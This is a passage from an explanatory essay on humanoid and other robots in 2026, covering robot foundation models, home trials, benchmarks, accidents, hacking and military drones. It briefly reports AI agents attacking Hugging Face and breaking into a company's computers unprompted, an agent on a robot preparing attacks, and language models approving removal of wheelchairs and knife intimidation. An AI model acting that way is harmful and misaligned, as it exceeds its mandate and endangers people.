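Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each plan covers one second, and the robot replaces it after about a third or half of that time. It can therefore adjust almost at once if somebody moves a cup. Figure's humanoids divide the work in a similar way. *Helix* describes a slower network that interprets the scene and a fast one that corrects the movement 200 times a second. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than the leading chatbots.

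The fourth step is harder than it may look because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the people who demonstrated a task reached round a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average of the two paths would knock the cup over. Many models avoid this with flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a single plan.

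Zuo, An and colleagues (2026), in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, set out the standard method. In training, the program takes a real movement plan *a* from a demonstration, a list of random numbers *ε* of the same length, and a random number *τ* between 0 and 1, and blends them:

x = (1 − τ)a + τε

The network *f* receives the blend, the value of *τ* and the context *c*, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint positions. It has to predict ε − a, the difference between the noise and the real movement. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

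average of ‖f(x, τ, c) − (ε − a)‖²

When the robot is working, there is no real plan to blend in. The program starts from pure noise, at τ = 1, and moves towards τ = 0 in *N* equal steps, each time subtracting a fraction of the network's prediction:

new x = x − f(x, τ, c)/N

Suppose the right value for one command is 2 and the random starting value is 10. A perfect network would predict the difference, 8, at every step. π0.7 uses five steps, so the program subtracts a fifth of 8, or 1.6, each time, and the value goes from 10 to 8.4, 6.8, 5.2, 3.6 and 2. The real network does this for hundreds of numbers at once, and a different random start may lead to a plan that goes round the other side of the cup.

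A robot's next movement usually continues its last one, so Zuo and colleagues generate each new movement from the robot's recent movements plus a little noise. Their method needs only one step and made π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, about 1.5 times as fast.

### Why backflips came before laundry

Robots could do backflips well before they could fold towels in a stranger's house, mainly because engineers can simulate acrobatics much better than housework. They know the weight of each part of the robot and the strength of each motor, the floor is usually hard and flat, and a fall is easy to detect and does no damage in simulation. Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that its software for balance and walking learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments running in parallel.

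Housework depends on details that simulators tend to get wrong. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* mentions friction, soft materials and lighting. Folding a towel involves all three. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* points out that a towel has no fixed shape and no single correct place to grip it, and that a slight slip of a finger can bunch the cloth. Dishes keep their shape, but a dishwasher rack leaves room for errors of only about a centimetre, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*.

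Engineers have mostly used recordings of people to teach robots to handle objects. The recordings show either operators guiding a robot or ordinary people doing chores, and each hour of them takes somebody an hour to make. A robot that does a perfect backflip may have had years of simulated practice at backflips but no practice at picking up a sock.

### Robot arms with new tasks

The main novelty in π0.7 was training on bad recordings. Engineers usually train a robot on only its best demonstrations, because a model that also sees clumsy ones learns something in between. Ai and colleagues kept the clumsy ones and labelled them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, the model trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings,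 while the one trained without labels could get worse.

Another network can draw pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A picture can specify a grip more exactly than words can. The pictures helped most when an instruction went against the pattern in the training data. For example, the data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, and the pictures were critical when the researchers asked for the reverse.

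On tasks in its training data, such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models.

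In the most striking test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had recordings of light two-armed robots folding laundry, but none of the larger arms doing it. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with those arms. In the recordings, operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

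The robot needed step-by-step instructions for longer tasks that were new to it. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, for example, takes several stages and up to five minutes, and simply asking the robot to do it would not have worked. A person could talk the robot through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those sessions to train a planner to give the instructions instead, and the robot did about as well with the planner as with the person.

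Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own model. Ai and colleagues also admit that, with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new. The robots were arms with simple two-jawed grippers, some on wheels. None was a humanoid, and none had to keep its balance.

### Three chores in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its humanoid robot, Figure 03, with a new model, Helix 2.5. Its tasks were to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics.

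Before each trial, people scattered the toys, left the towels crumpled or messed up the bed. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the test objects did not appear in the recordings of the chores. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary, gives the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | What counted as success | Pretrained on human behaviour | Not pretrained |
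|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, but the counts work out to 8%. A robot got no credit for an unfinished chore, and it failed if it ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

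The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. Both versions of the model had the same design and the same training on the three chores, so the recordings must account for nearly all of the difference. According to 凤凰网, no test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the recordings mostly showed other activities.

The scoring makes the robots look clumsier than they were. If each toy were an independent attempt, a robot that cleared all of about 14 toys 40% of the time would succeed with each toy about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot misses the last toy, changes its angle and tries again. In another video, the robot takes more than five minutes on four towels.

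"Zero-shot" here means only that the homes and the objects were new. Figure had already trained the robots to do all three chores, using recordings from other places and a separate version of the model for each chore. The company did not report whether the bed-making version could fold a towel.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two people who work on robots soon objected. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed out that Figure's robots had failed 183 times. Sunday reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, although each attempt involved one garment rather than four towels in a row. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further, arguing that a robot generalises only if it works every time it is put in a new place,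 and that Figure's results therefore prove that learning by imitation does not generalise.

Ensslen's definition is too strict to be very useful. The rise from 8% to 56% happened in homes the robots had never entered, and it is hard to explain unless something carried over from the recordings. The better objection is that the robots only did known chores in new homes, while a general-purpose robot would also need to manage new chores. The sweet potato task is closer to a test of that, and the robot needed a coach to do it. The homes may also have been easy ones, since 极客公园's writer thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

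According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure doesn't claim to have solved the general problem, but it expects more data to help. When it trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the last, the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. Better predictions of the next movement don't necessarily mean more finished chores, though, and Figure has not published how chore completion changes with more data. The result therefore doesn't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

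### Five chores in a row

A household robot would have to do many jobs in a day. If it succeeds at each job 56% of the time, and success at one does not affect the next, its chance of finishing five in a row is about 5.5% (0.56⁵).

| Success at each task | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

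To finish five tasks in a row nine times out of ten, a robot would need to succeed at each about 98% of the time. At the 80% rate that π0.7 reached with shirts, it would finish all five only one time in three.

The calculation probably slightly understates the chance of finishing all five tasks. Failures tend to cluster, because a dark room or a slippery floor makes every chore harder, so unbroken runs of success are more common than they would be if the tasks were independent. A robot that noticed it had failed could also try again. One retry per task would raise the success rate for each from 56% to about 81%, and the chance of finishing all five to about a third. Retrying only works if the first attempt did no damage, which is much more likely with a towel than with a wine glass.

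### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose their own tests, so tests run by others are a useful comparison. In *PhAIL* (2026), a blind benchmark on real robots, the operator did not know which model was in control. The task was to move items from one bin to another. None of the four public models could do this without extra training, so all of them were first trained on 449 recordings, about 13 hours in total.

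*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested models' common sense, for instance in picking up a partly hidden object. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time at any task. The models had quite different designs but tended to fail in the same ways, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps their training data. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), 12 VLAs scored between 6.6% and 57.0% zero-shot, averaging 22.3%, and larger models did not consistently do better.

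These scores are much lower than the companies' own, partly because outsiders can usually test only released models. *PhAIL* and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* both used π0.5, which is two versions older than π0.7. Companies can also pick tasks that suit their robots. The best models probably perform closer to the companies' scores on chores like the ones the companies chose, and closer to the outsiders' scores on everything else.

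A little training on a new task can make a robot much better at it. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a robot model called GR00T N1.6 averaged 38.9% on six tasks after 10 demonstrations of each, and 95.6% after 50. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models failed at many new tasks without training on them, but that a single demonstration, followed by about six hours of practice, made a real two-armed robot noticeably better at one.

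This much training is practical for a factory, because its robot may do the same job for years. But a family is unlikely to demonstrate every chore 50 times, or to keep putting toys back on the floor for six hours while the robot practises.

### Hands, data, wear and people nearby

Hands may be the hardest remaining problem. Scientific American points out that a person can find a shirt in a packed gym bag by feeling for its texture and shape, without taking everything out. Most robot hands have little sense of touch. Figure added palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors with Helix 02, the model before Helix 2.5. These help when the hand blocks the view from the head.

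Many robots that engineers use to train AI models don't have hands. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the 20 kinds of robot they used to train their model LingBot-VLA 2.0. Sixteen have only grippers, so a model can't learn from them how to roll a coin between its fingers. The other four have hands with six independent movements each, whereas a human hand has more than 20.

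Data is also scarce. Wu and colleagues started with about 90,000 hours of robot recordings and 20,000 hours of video that people filmed from their own point of view. After removing jerky, blurred or otherwise useless material, they had 60,000 hours left, which is less than seven years. Ken Goldberg estimated that robots were 100,000 years of data behind language models. According to 腾讯科技, Figure collects about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it would need nearly 50 years to close the gap.

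Goldberg also doubts that pictures of people can teach a robot much, because they don't record the exact motions. The results in the 30 homes are evidence against the strongest version of that doubt, because Figure's recordings of people clearly helped, even though its robots' hands differ from human hands.

The tests provide almost no evidence about wear. Figure limited its trials to 15 minutes for the toys, 12 for the towels and 4 for the bed, so all 420 trials took at most about 72 hours of robot time. By comparison, the F.02 at BMW ran for more than 1,250 hours. A hand that survives 72 hours of testing may still be too fragile for a year of use, and the small motors and joints that make a hand more capable also give it more parts that can break.

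Safety is harder for a walking humanoid than for a factory arm. The arm can stop when a person comes too close, but the humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power may make the heavy machine fall on someone nearby. Figure counted every trial in which a person stepped in for safety as a failure, but it would help to know how many there were.

### Brooks's forecast

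Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is probably the best-known sceptic. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published on September 26, 2025 (Edwards, 2025), argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. Brooks put the first profitable use of humanoids "even with minimal dexterity" more than ten years away, and advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

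Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". Nvidia sells chips used to train robots, so Huang has a commercial interest in that prediction. Brooks was still skeptical in February 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his view that Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants was "pure fantasy thinking".

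Brooks's claim about dexterity has held up less well than the date he gave. Within about a year of his essay, robots running π0.7 had peeled vegetables and turned a shirt inside out, a five-fingered hand controlled by Google's model had tied knots, and a humanoid had folded towels in strangers' homes. The π0.7 robots used grippers, so their results don't strictly count against a claim about humanoids, but the other two results do. None of this comes close to a human hand, as Brooks could reply, but he was willing to bet against even minimal dexterity making money.

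The date is still open. A robot that can fold towels may still lose money, and nobody has published accounts showing that a humanoid in a factory or home earns more than it costs. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks also argues that machines that lift real loads can't shrink as computer chips did, and that their price might fall by a factor of four at most. Better software doesn't solve that problem. In *π0.5* (2025), however, Physical Intelligence calls generalisation, rather than dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics, and results have since improved most in that area.

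Ten years seems to me too long an estimate for robots in simple jobs, but not clearly too long for a robot that can do any household chore. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they won't look like today's models or like people.

### Robots and software agents

Software agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The new tasks that π0.7 learned from a coach took about five minutes, and an eight-hour day is almost 100 times as long. This comparison is rough because a slow robot may take five minutes to do what a person does in one, so the real gap could be wider. 腾讯科技 mentions that Helix 02 once worked for 200 hours on a logistics job, but that job repeated the short task of handling a parcel.

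A software agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix it within seconds, and it can usually undo its mistakes. A robot that practises on real objects can go only as fast as the objects move, and it often needs a person to reset the room.

Robots may catch up faster than this suggests, because general models can help them without much robot data. *VLMs are Native Action Models* also tested a general vision-language model that had seen no demonstrations of the six tasks. After the researchers explicitly linked it to the movements the robot could make, it averaged 79.4%, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 33% to 100%. GR00T N1.6 needed between 30 and 40 demonstrations per task to reach the same average. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect, because it can try an unfamiliar task, look at the result and correct itself, whereas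 an ordinary VLA may repeat the movement that failed.

### Whether humanoids act by themselves

The third claim in the robot image, that the machine acts by itself, is now true in a limited sense. Nobody steered Figure's robots through the successful trials in the 30 homes. The software determined where they stood, which toy they picked up next and whether they tried again after a miss. Musk dismissed the demonstrations on the internet as pre-programmed or remote-controlled in July 2026, but two months later there was more evidence against him.

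People still chose the robots' chores, collected the recordings, set the time limits and provided the rooms. The Terminator pursues a goal for days and makes new plans when old ones fail, all while people fight back. In the homes where Figure tested its robots, nobody hid toys or shut doors to hinder them, yet they left the living room unfinished in 84 of 140 attempts.

Better planning models could quite quickly extend what a humanoid does without instructions, since the planner and the body are separate parts. In 2026, however, the AI systems that had acted most independently were programs without robot bodies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, picked a target that nobody had given them.

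## What harm robots have done, and how it came about

Robots have hurt and killed many people, mostly because a machine moved while someone stood too close or because an army built it as a weapon. There is no public record of a real humanoid hurting someone on purpose, as machines do in films. Hackers have also taken over household robots, and researchers have found that language models will accept orders to do harm. A photograph of an injury looks much the same whatever the cause, but the robot image suggests only a hostile machine.

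Accidents are the oldest kind of harm robots have done. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. In most of them, a stationary robot struck a worker. Nearly all factory robots in those years were arms repeating movements an engineer had set, so they could kill someone without having anything like a goal.

### Humanoids that hit people

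In the best-known accident with a humanoid, a Unitree G1 in a clown wig spun round and kicked a small boy in the stomach while performing at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, around the start of June 2026. Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that the boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured. Someone posted the viral video on Reddit under the title "Robot goes rogue and kicks child".

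*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation. Shows of this kind use programmed moves, and the boy leaned in during a spinning kick. Robots like the G1 can perform complicated routines but are still bad at noticing sudden changes around them. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026), a weaker source because RT is a Russian state broadcaster, adds that the boy's parents said staff were controlling the robot. Both accounts could be true if an operator started a preprogrammed kick, and in neither did the robot target the boy.

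Lim estimates the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to being hit by a 10-kilogram object. That estimate is probably too low, because a 10-kilogram object exerts about 100 newtons just by resting on something. According to Prada, the G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, which would give a push of about 170 newtons at the end of a 60-centimetre leg, before counting the speed of the foot. The experts in Lim's report thought even a 100-newton kick could damage a young child's internal organs.

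Lim mentions two similar cases. In March, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province swung its arm and injured a child, and at a robot sports event another robot left its track and ran into a spectator. All three accidents happened in front of crowds, which is unsurprising when so many humanoids are used for entertainment. A rope a few metres from the performers would probably have prevented the two injuries to children. The rope would protect people from a heavy moving object, and would work equally well if the robot had no AI.

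### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious safety claims against a maker of humanoids come from Robert Gruendel, who was head of product safety at Figure until the company fired him in September 2025. He sued in federal court in California on November 21, claiming that he was fired for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

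Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarizes Gruendel's complaint. In July 2025 he tested how hard the F.02, the model that worked at BMW, could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. By his calculation, that was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that an F.02 malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

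Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the same complaint, lists other allegations. A robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Staff stood near the machines without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. Figure gave up on certifying its emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Figure denies this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that Figure gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction", and that a few weeks earlier it had praised his work and raised his pay by $10,000. These details support his claim that the firing was retaliation, but they do not show that the robots were as dangerous as he says. As of December 2026, no trial had tested any of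 the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The force figures are believable, since a machine that can haul heavy carts can also hit hard. Cars can break skulls too, but people accept them because of brakes, licences and crash statistics. Gruendel's more damaging claim may therefore be that Figure had no formal way to report incidents when he arrived. If he is right, a lack of recorded injuries at the company in that period would be little evidence that its robots were safe.

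Figure also has far more robots now. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in November 2026 that "well over a thousand" of them share a campus with 700 to 800 staff.

Gruendel's complaint describes a powerful machine that makes mistakes near people, and he says Figure was in a hurry. Gizmodo jokes that the company's leaders got rid of him to "build their terminators in peace", but nothing in the published allegations suggests that the robot was aiming at the employee by the refrigerator.

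### Robots that outsiders can take over

Robots can also be hijacked deliberately, by an attacker who may be nowhere near them. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and the larger H1. It let an attacker within wireless range take complete control of a robot, which could then pass the attack on to other Unitree robots nearby. The researchers said that they had written to Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. After the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon send the updates to customers.

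The same month, Makris and Finisterre released a paper called *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics. They found that a G1 sent sensor data and system status to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator. They also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could prepare attacks on other computers. Alias Robotics sells protection against such problems, which is a reason to be a little careful with the paper's more alarming language, but other researchers can check the transmissions.

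No one seems to have reported an injury from a hacked humanoid. The closest real case was in 2024, when hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one to chase a family's dog. A robot vacuum can't do much worse than that, but a hacked humanoid has arms and might be able to pick up a kitchen knife.

A break-in of this kind is a software attack whose last step is physical. The attacker finds a flaw, sends commands over a network and perhaps never sees the victim, just as in the theft of a bank password. An AI could be the attacker, since AI agents have already broken into the computers of a company they had no business with. The AI would not need to own a robot beforehand, and the robot's shape would not matter.

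This counts strongly against claim 6, that destroying the body ends the threat. If someone smashed a hijacked G1, the attacker would still have access to every other robot with the same flaw. The remedy is a software update, which reaches all the robots at once but depends on the maker responding to reports of the flaw.

### Language models that accept harmful orders

A person with ordinary access can also tell a robot to do something harmful. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would agree to such requests. The researchers described situations to the models in words and recorded the answers, so no robot moved.

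One set of tests looked for discrimination. The researchers gave the models tasks a robot might have around people, such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand, judging who was a security risk or picking whom to rescue. They varied the description of the person, and the models' answers changed with race, disability, religion and nationality. For example, some models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

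The other set asked the models whether harmful tasks were acceptable and whether a robot could feasibly do them. Every model failed, and all of them approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. Several found it acceptable for a robot to intimidate office workers by waving a kitchen knife at them. Other research has found that people can sometimes get robot-controlling language models to ignore their safeguards.

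The models dated from about 2023 and 2024, so the exact results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. A model that rates a task as acceptable might also be unable to carry it out, particularly in a robot that could drop the knife. The wheelchair example should stay relevant longer than the rest. Moving someone's wheelchair is fine if its owner is in bed and wants it out of the way, but cruel if the owner is about to stand up. A model can't distinguish these cases from the instruction alone. It has to use observations of the room to predict what will happen next, and it could fail at that even if it never accepted an openly violent order.

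These failures are almost the reverse of the one in *The Terminator*, where Skynet stops obeying people. The models in these tests were too willing to obey, and the bad intention would have come from whoever gave the order. A better-trained model would refuse orders more often. That is desirable in a kitchen, but the films present a robot's refusal to obey people as the start of a catastrophe.

### The machines that kill in Ukraine

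Weapons are the only large category of robots that people build to hurt other people. The war in Ukraine has involved far more of these robots than any earlier war, and most of them fly. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British researchers on land warfare, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon.

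Robots on wheels and tracks are spreading fast too. Ukraine's forces used them in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the monthly figure had passed 25,000 by August. In January, at least, most of the work was logistics. The robots bring ammunition and food to the front and carry wounded soldiers back, because drones overhead make it extremely dangerous for people to walk there.

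Some robots are used in combat. Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, describes the Droid TW 12.7, an armed robot that held a position against Russian attackers for 45 days, working about two days at a time under remote control. Soldiers also turned an old armoured personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines, according to a battalion commander quoted by Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb*. The Ukrainian army has begun to organise units around such machines, and Tucha (2026) interviews the commander of one in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*.

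President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said that Russian soldiers surrendered a position to robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present and no Ukrainian losses. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* links this to an operation north of Kharkiv in December 2025, which used 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of armed ground robots. The Wall Street Journal watched footage of a ground robot firing a machine gun at the Russian line in that attack. The newspaper confirmed that Ukraine took the position but did not report any surrender, so the evidence for the surrender is Zelenskyy's statement.

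Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, thinks ground robots will struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. The Droid TW 12.7 did hold for 45 days, but only at one position. In Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026), an officer says that robots near the city of Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions and now survive three or four, because of mines and drones.

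If the whole front were as dangerous as Kupiansk, 25,000 missions would use up 6,250 to 8,300 robots in a month. The world's humanoid makers shipped only about 5,300 a month that summer. Ukraine's real losses must be lower, since other places are presumably safer, but the comparison helps explain the shape of these machines. An army that loses robots at anything like this rate needs them to be cheap and easy to replace, and four wheels and a gun mount are much simpler than two legs and two hands.

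### How much the weapons decide for themselves

People steer most of these machines. The pilot of a small attack drone teleoperates it, usually wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, and flies it and its bomb into the target.

Jamming has pushed the drones towards more independence. Both sides block radio signals near the front, and a drone that loses its signal in the last few hundred metres will probably miss. Some newer drones therefore work in this way:

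1. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen.
2. Software finds the same object in each new image from the camera.
3. The software steers the drone so that the object stays in the middle of the picture.
4. If the signal fails, the drone carries on to the target without the pilot.

A person still chooses what to attack, but nobody can call the drone off once the signal is lost. If a soldier surrenders or a child runs out in the final seconds, the software probably won't stop the attack.

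Armies also use AI for narrower jobs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes a remote-controlled gun that uses AI to track attack drones and aim at them more accurately. The target is another machine, so a mistake is less likely to kill a person, though stray bullets could still hit someone.

Weapons that choose their own targets exist, but it is hard to establish what they have done. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a link to an operator, against retreating soldiers. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while working alone. That would be hard to prove either way, because a drone's wreck looks the same whether or not a person was steering it.

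So weapons are only modest evidence for claim 3, that the machine acts by itself. That evidence is growing because jamming puts an army at a disadvantage if its drones need a pilot until the end. Armies have no similar incentive to build a machine with its own reasons for fighting, and a drone that follows a truck across a field has no more of a motive than a heat-seeking missile does.

### A humanoid soldier

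At least one company has tried to arm a humanoid robot. Foundation, a San Francisco startup, first offered robots for factories and turned to defence during 2025. Its Phantom MK-1 can use small arms, from pistols to M-16 rifles, according to *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026). Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, spoke of "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers".

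In DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*, LeBlanc argues on practical grounds that a humanlike robot could eventually use any weapon a person can, and that its heat would look like a person's and confuse the enemy. Foundation also planned to train the robot to put explosives on doors. Companies make the same argument for humanoids in factories, but it is weaker for guns, because bolting a machine gun to a vehicle is easier than teaching a robot to hold one. Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a company that makes laundry robots, watched a video of the Phantom loading mortar shells and replied that "you just make an auto turret".

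In March 2026 Time reported that Foundation had delivered two Phantoms to Ukraine in February. Other outlets repeated the story, and Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* said gun-shooting humanoids on the front lines were "becoming less of a dystopian fantasy". But according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), a journalist who travelled with Foundation's team said the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, said no demonstration took place. LeBlanc later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

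Foundation's other claims have not proved much more reliable. Several outlets reported that it had $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Federal records list no contracts of that size for Foundation, and its subsidiary's four contracts total $3.22 million. During a visit in July, the MK-1 failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* points out that the robot can carry only about 44 pounds and is not waterproof. Rain would therefore make it hard to use in Ukraine in autumn. By December LeBlanc was suing the company and its chief executive. He says the company had failed to pay its staff, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).

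One failing startup doesn't prove that humanoid soldiers are impossible. Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind what the market expects. His estimate is about as pessimistic as Brooks's forecast for humanoids in general and could turn out wrong in the same way. But even The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*, which accepted the story of the trip to Ukraine, states that no humanoid has fired a weapon in a conflict, and there is no sign that one has since.

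| | Small flying drones | Ground robots | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in Ukraine | Both sides use them in very large numbers | More than 25,000 missions in August 2026 | No confirmed use |
| Usual control | A pilot, sometimes with software for the last stretch | A remote operator | None in combat |
| Harm | Much of the destruction near the front, and many civilian deaths | Some have fired on soldiers or carried bombs | None known in combat |

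The weapons are the strongest evidence in the record for claim 4, that the body is the means of harm. A drone kills by flying into people, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the real danger of AI is in data centres. The weapons also count against claim 2, because almost nothing about them is humanlike. Police use fits the same pattern. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot that ran on tracks.

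The robot image fits the hijacked G1 and the attack drone in different ways. The G1 has a humanlike body, but the danger lies in a flaw that thousands of other robots share. The drone is itself the danger, but it looks like a toy helicopter. No single picture from a film about robots would suit both cases.

### If humanoids move into homes

Cheap household humanoids could greatly change the number of injuries. Adcock said in November 2026 that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months. He added that the company would have to prove the robots safe and reliable before selling them to consumers.

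Proving that a robot rarely causes serious injuries takes many hours of operation. If a robot has run for *n* hours without seriously hurting anyone, the highest injury rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/*n* per hour. (At a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of no serious injury in *n* hours is roughly e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.) Figure's home trials lasted 72 hours or less, so even if nobody was hurt, they could not rule out a rate of one serious injury per 24 hours of operation.

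Suppose a regulator wanted to be sure that a robot would cause fewer than one serious injury in 100,000 hours. The maker would need 300,000 hours without a serious injury, which is 240 times as long as the F.02 worked at BMW. A thousand robots running eight hours a day could log those hours in about five and a half weeks, and Figure says it has more than a thousand. But the robots would have to run in homes with toddlers, dogs and stairs, because hours in an office full of engineers would not show what happens when a child gets close to a robot.

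Suppose the robots pass and people buy a million of them, each working 1,000 hours a year. At one serious injury per 100,000 hours, they would seriously injure 10,000 people a year. Some of those accidents would be on video, many with titles like the one on Reddit. Claim 4 would be true in the same small, ordinary way that it is true of ladders and lawnmowers. The robots might still be worth having if they prevented falls among old people or did dangerous jobs.

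Makers can reduce the danger by making robots lighter and weaker, but a weak robot can't lift a laundry basket, let alone help someone out of a bath. Hacking would be a bigger problem in homes than in factories, because a factory has technicians who install updates and a fence around the dangerous machines, while a family may not know that its robot needs an update.

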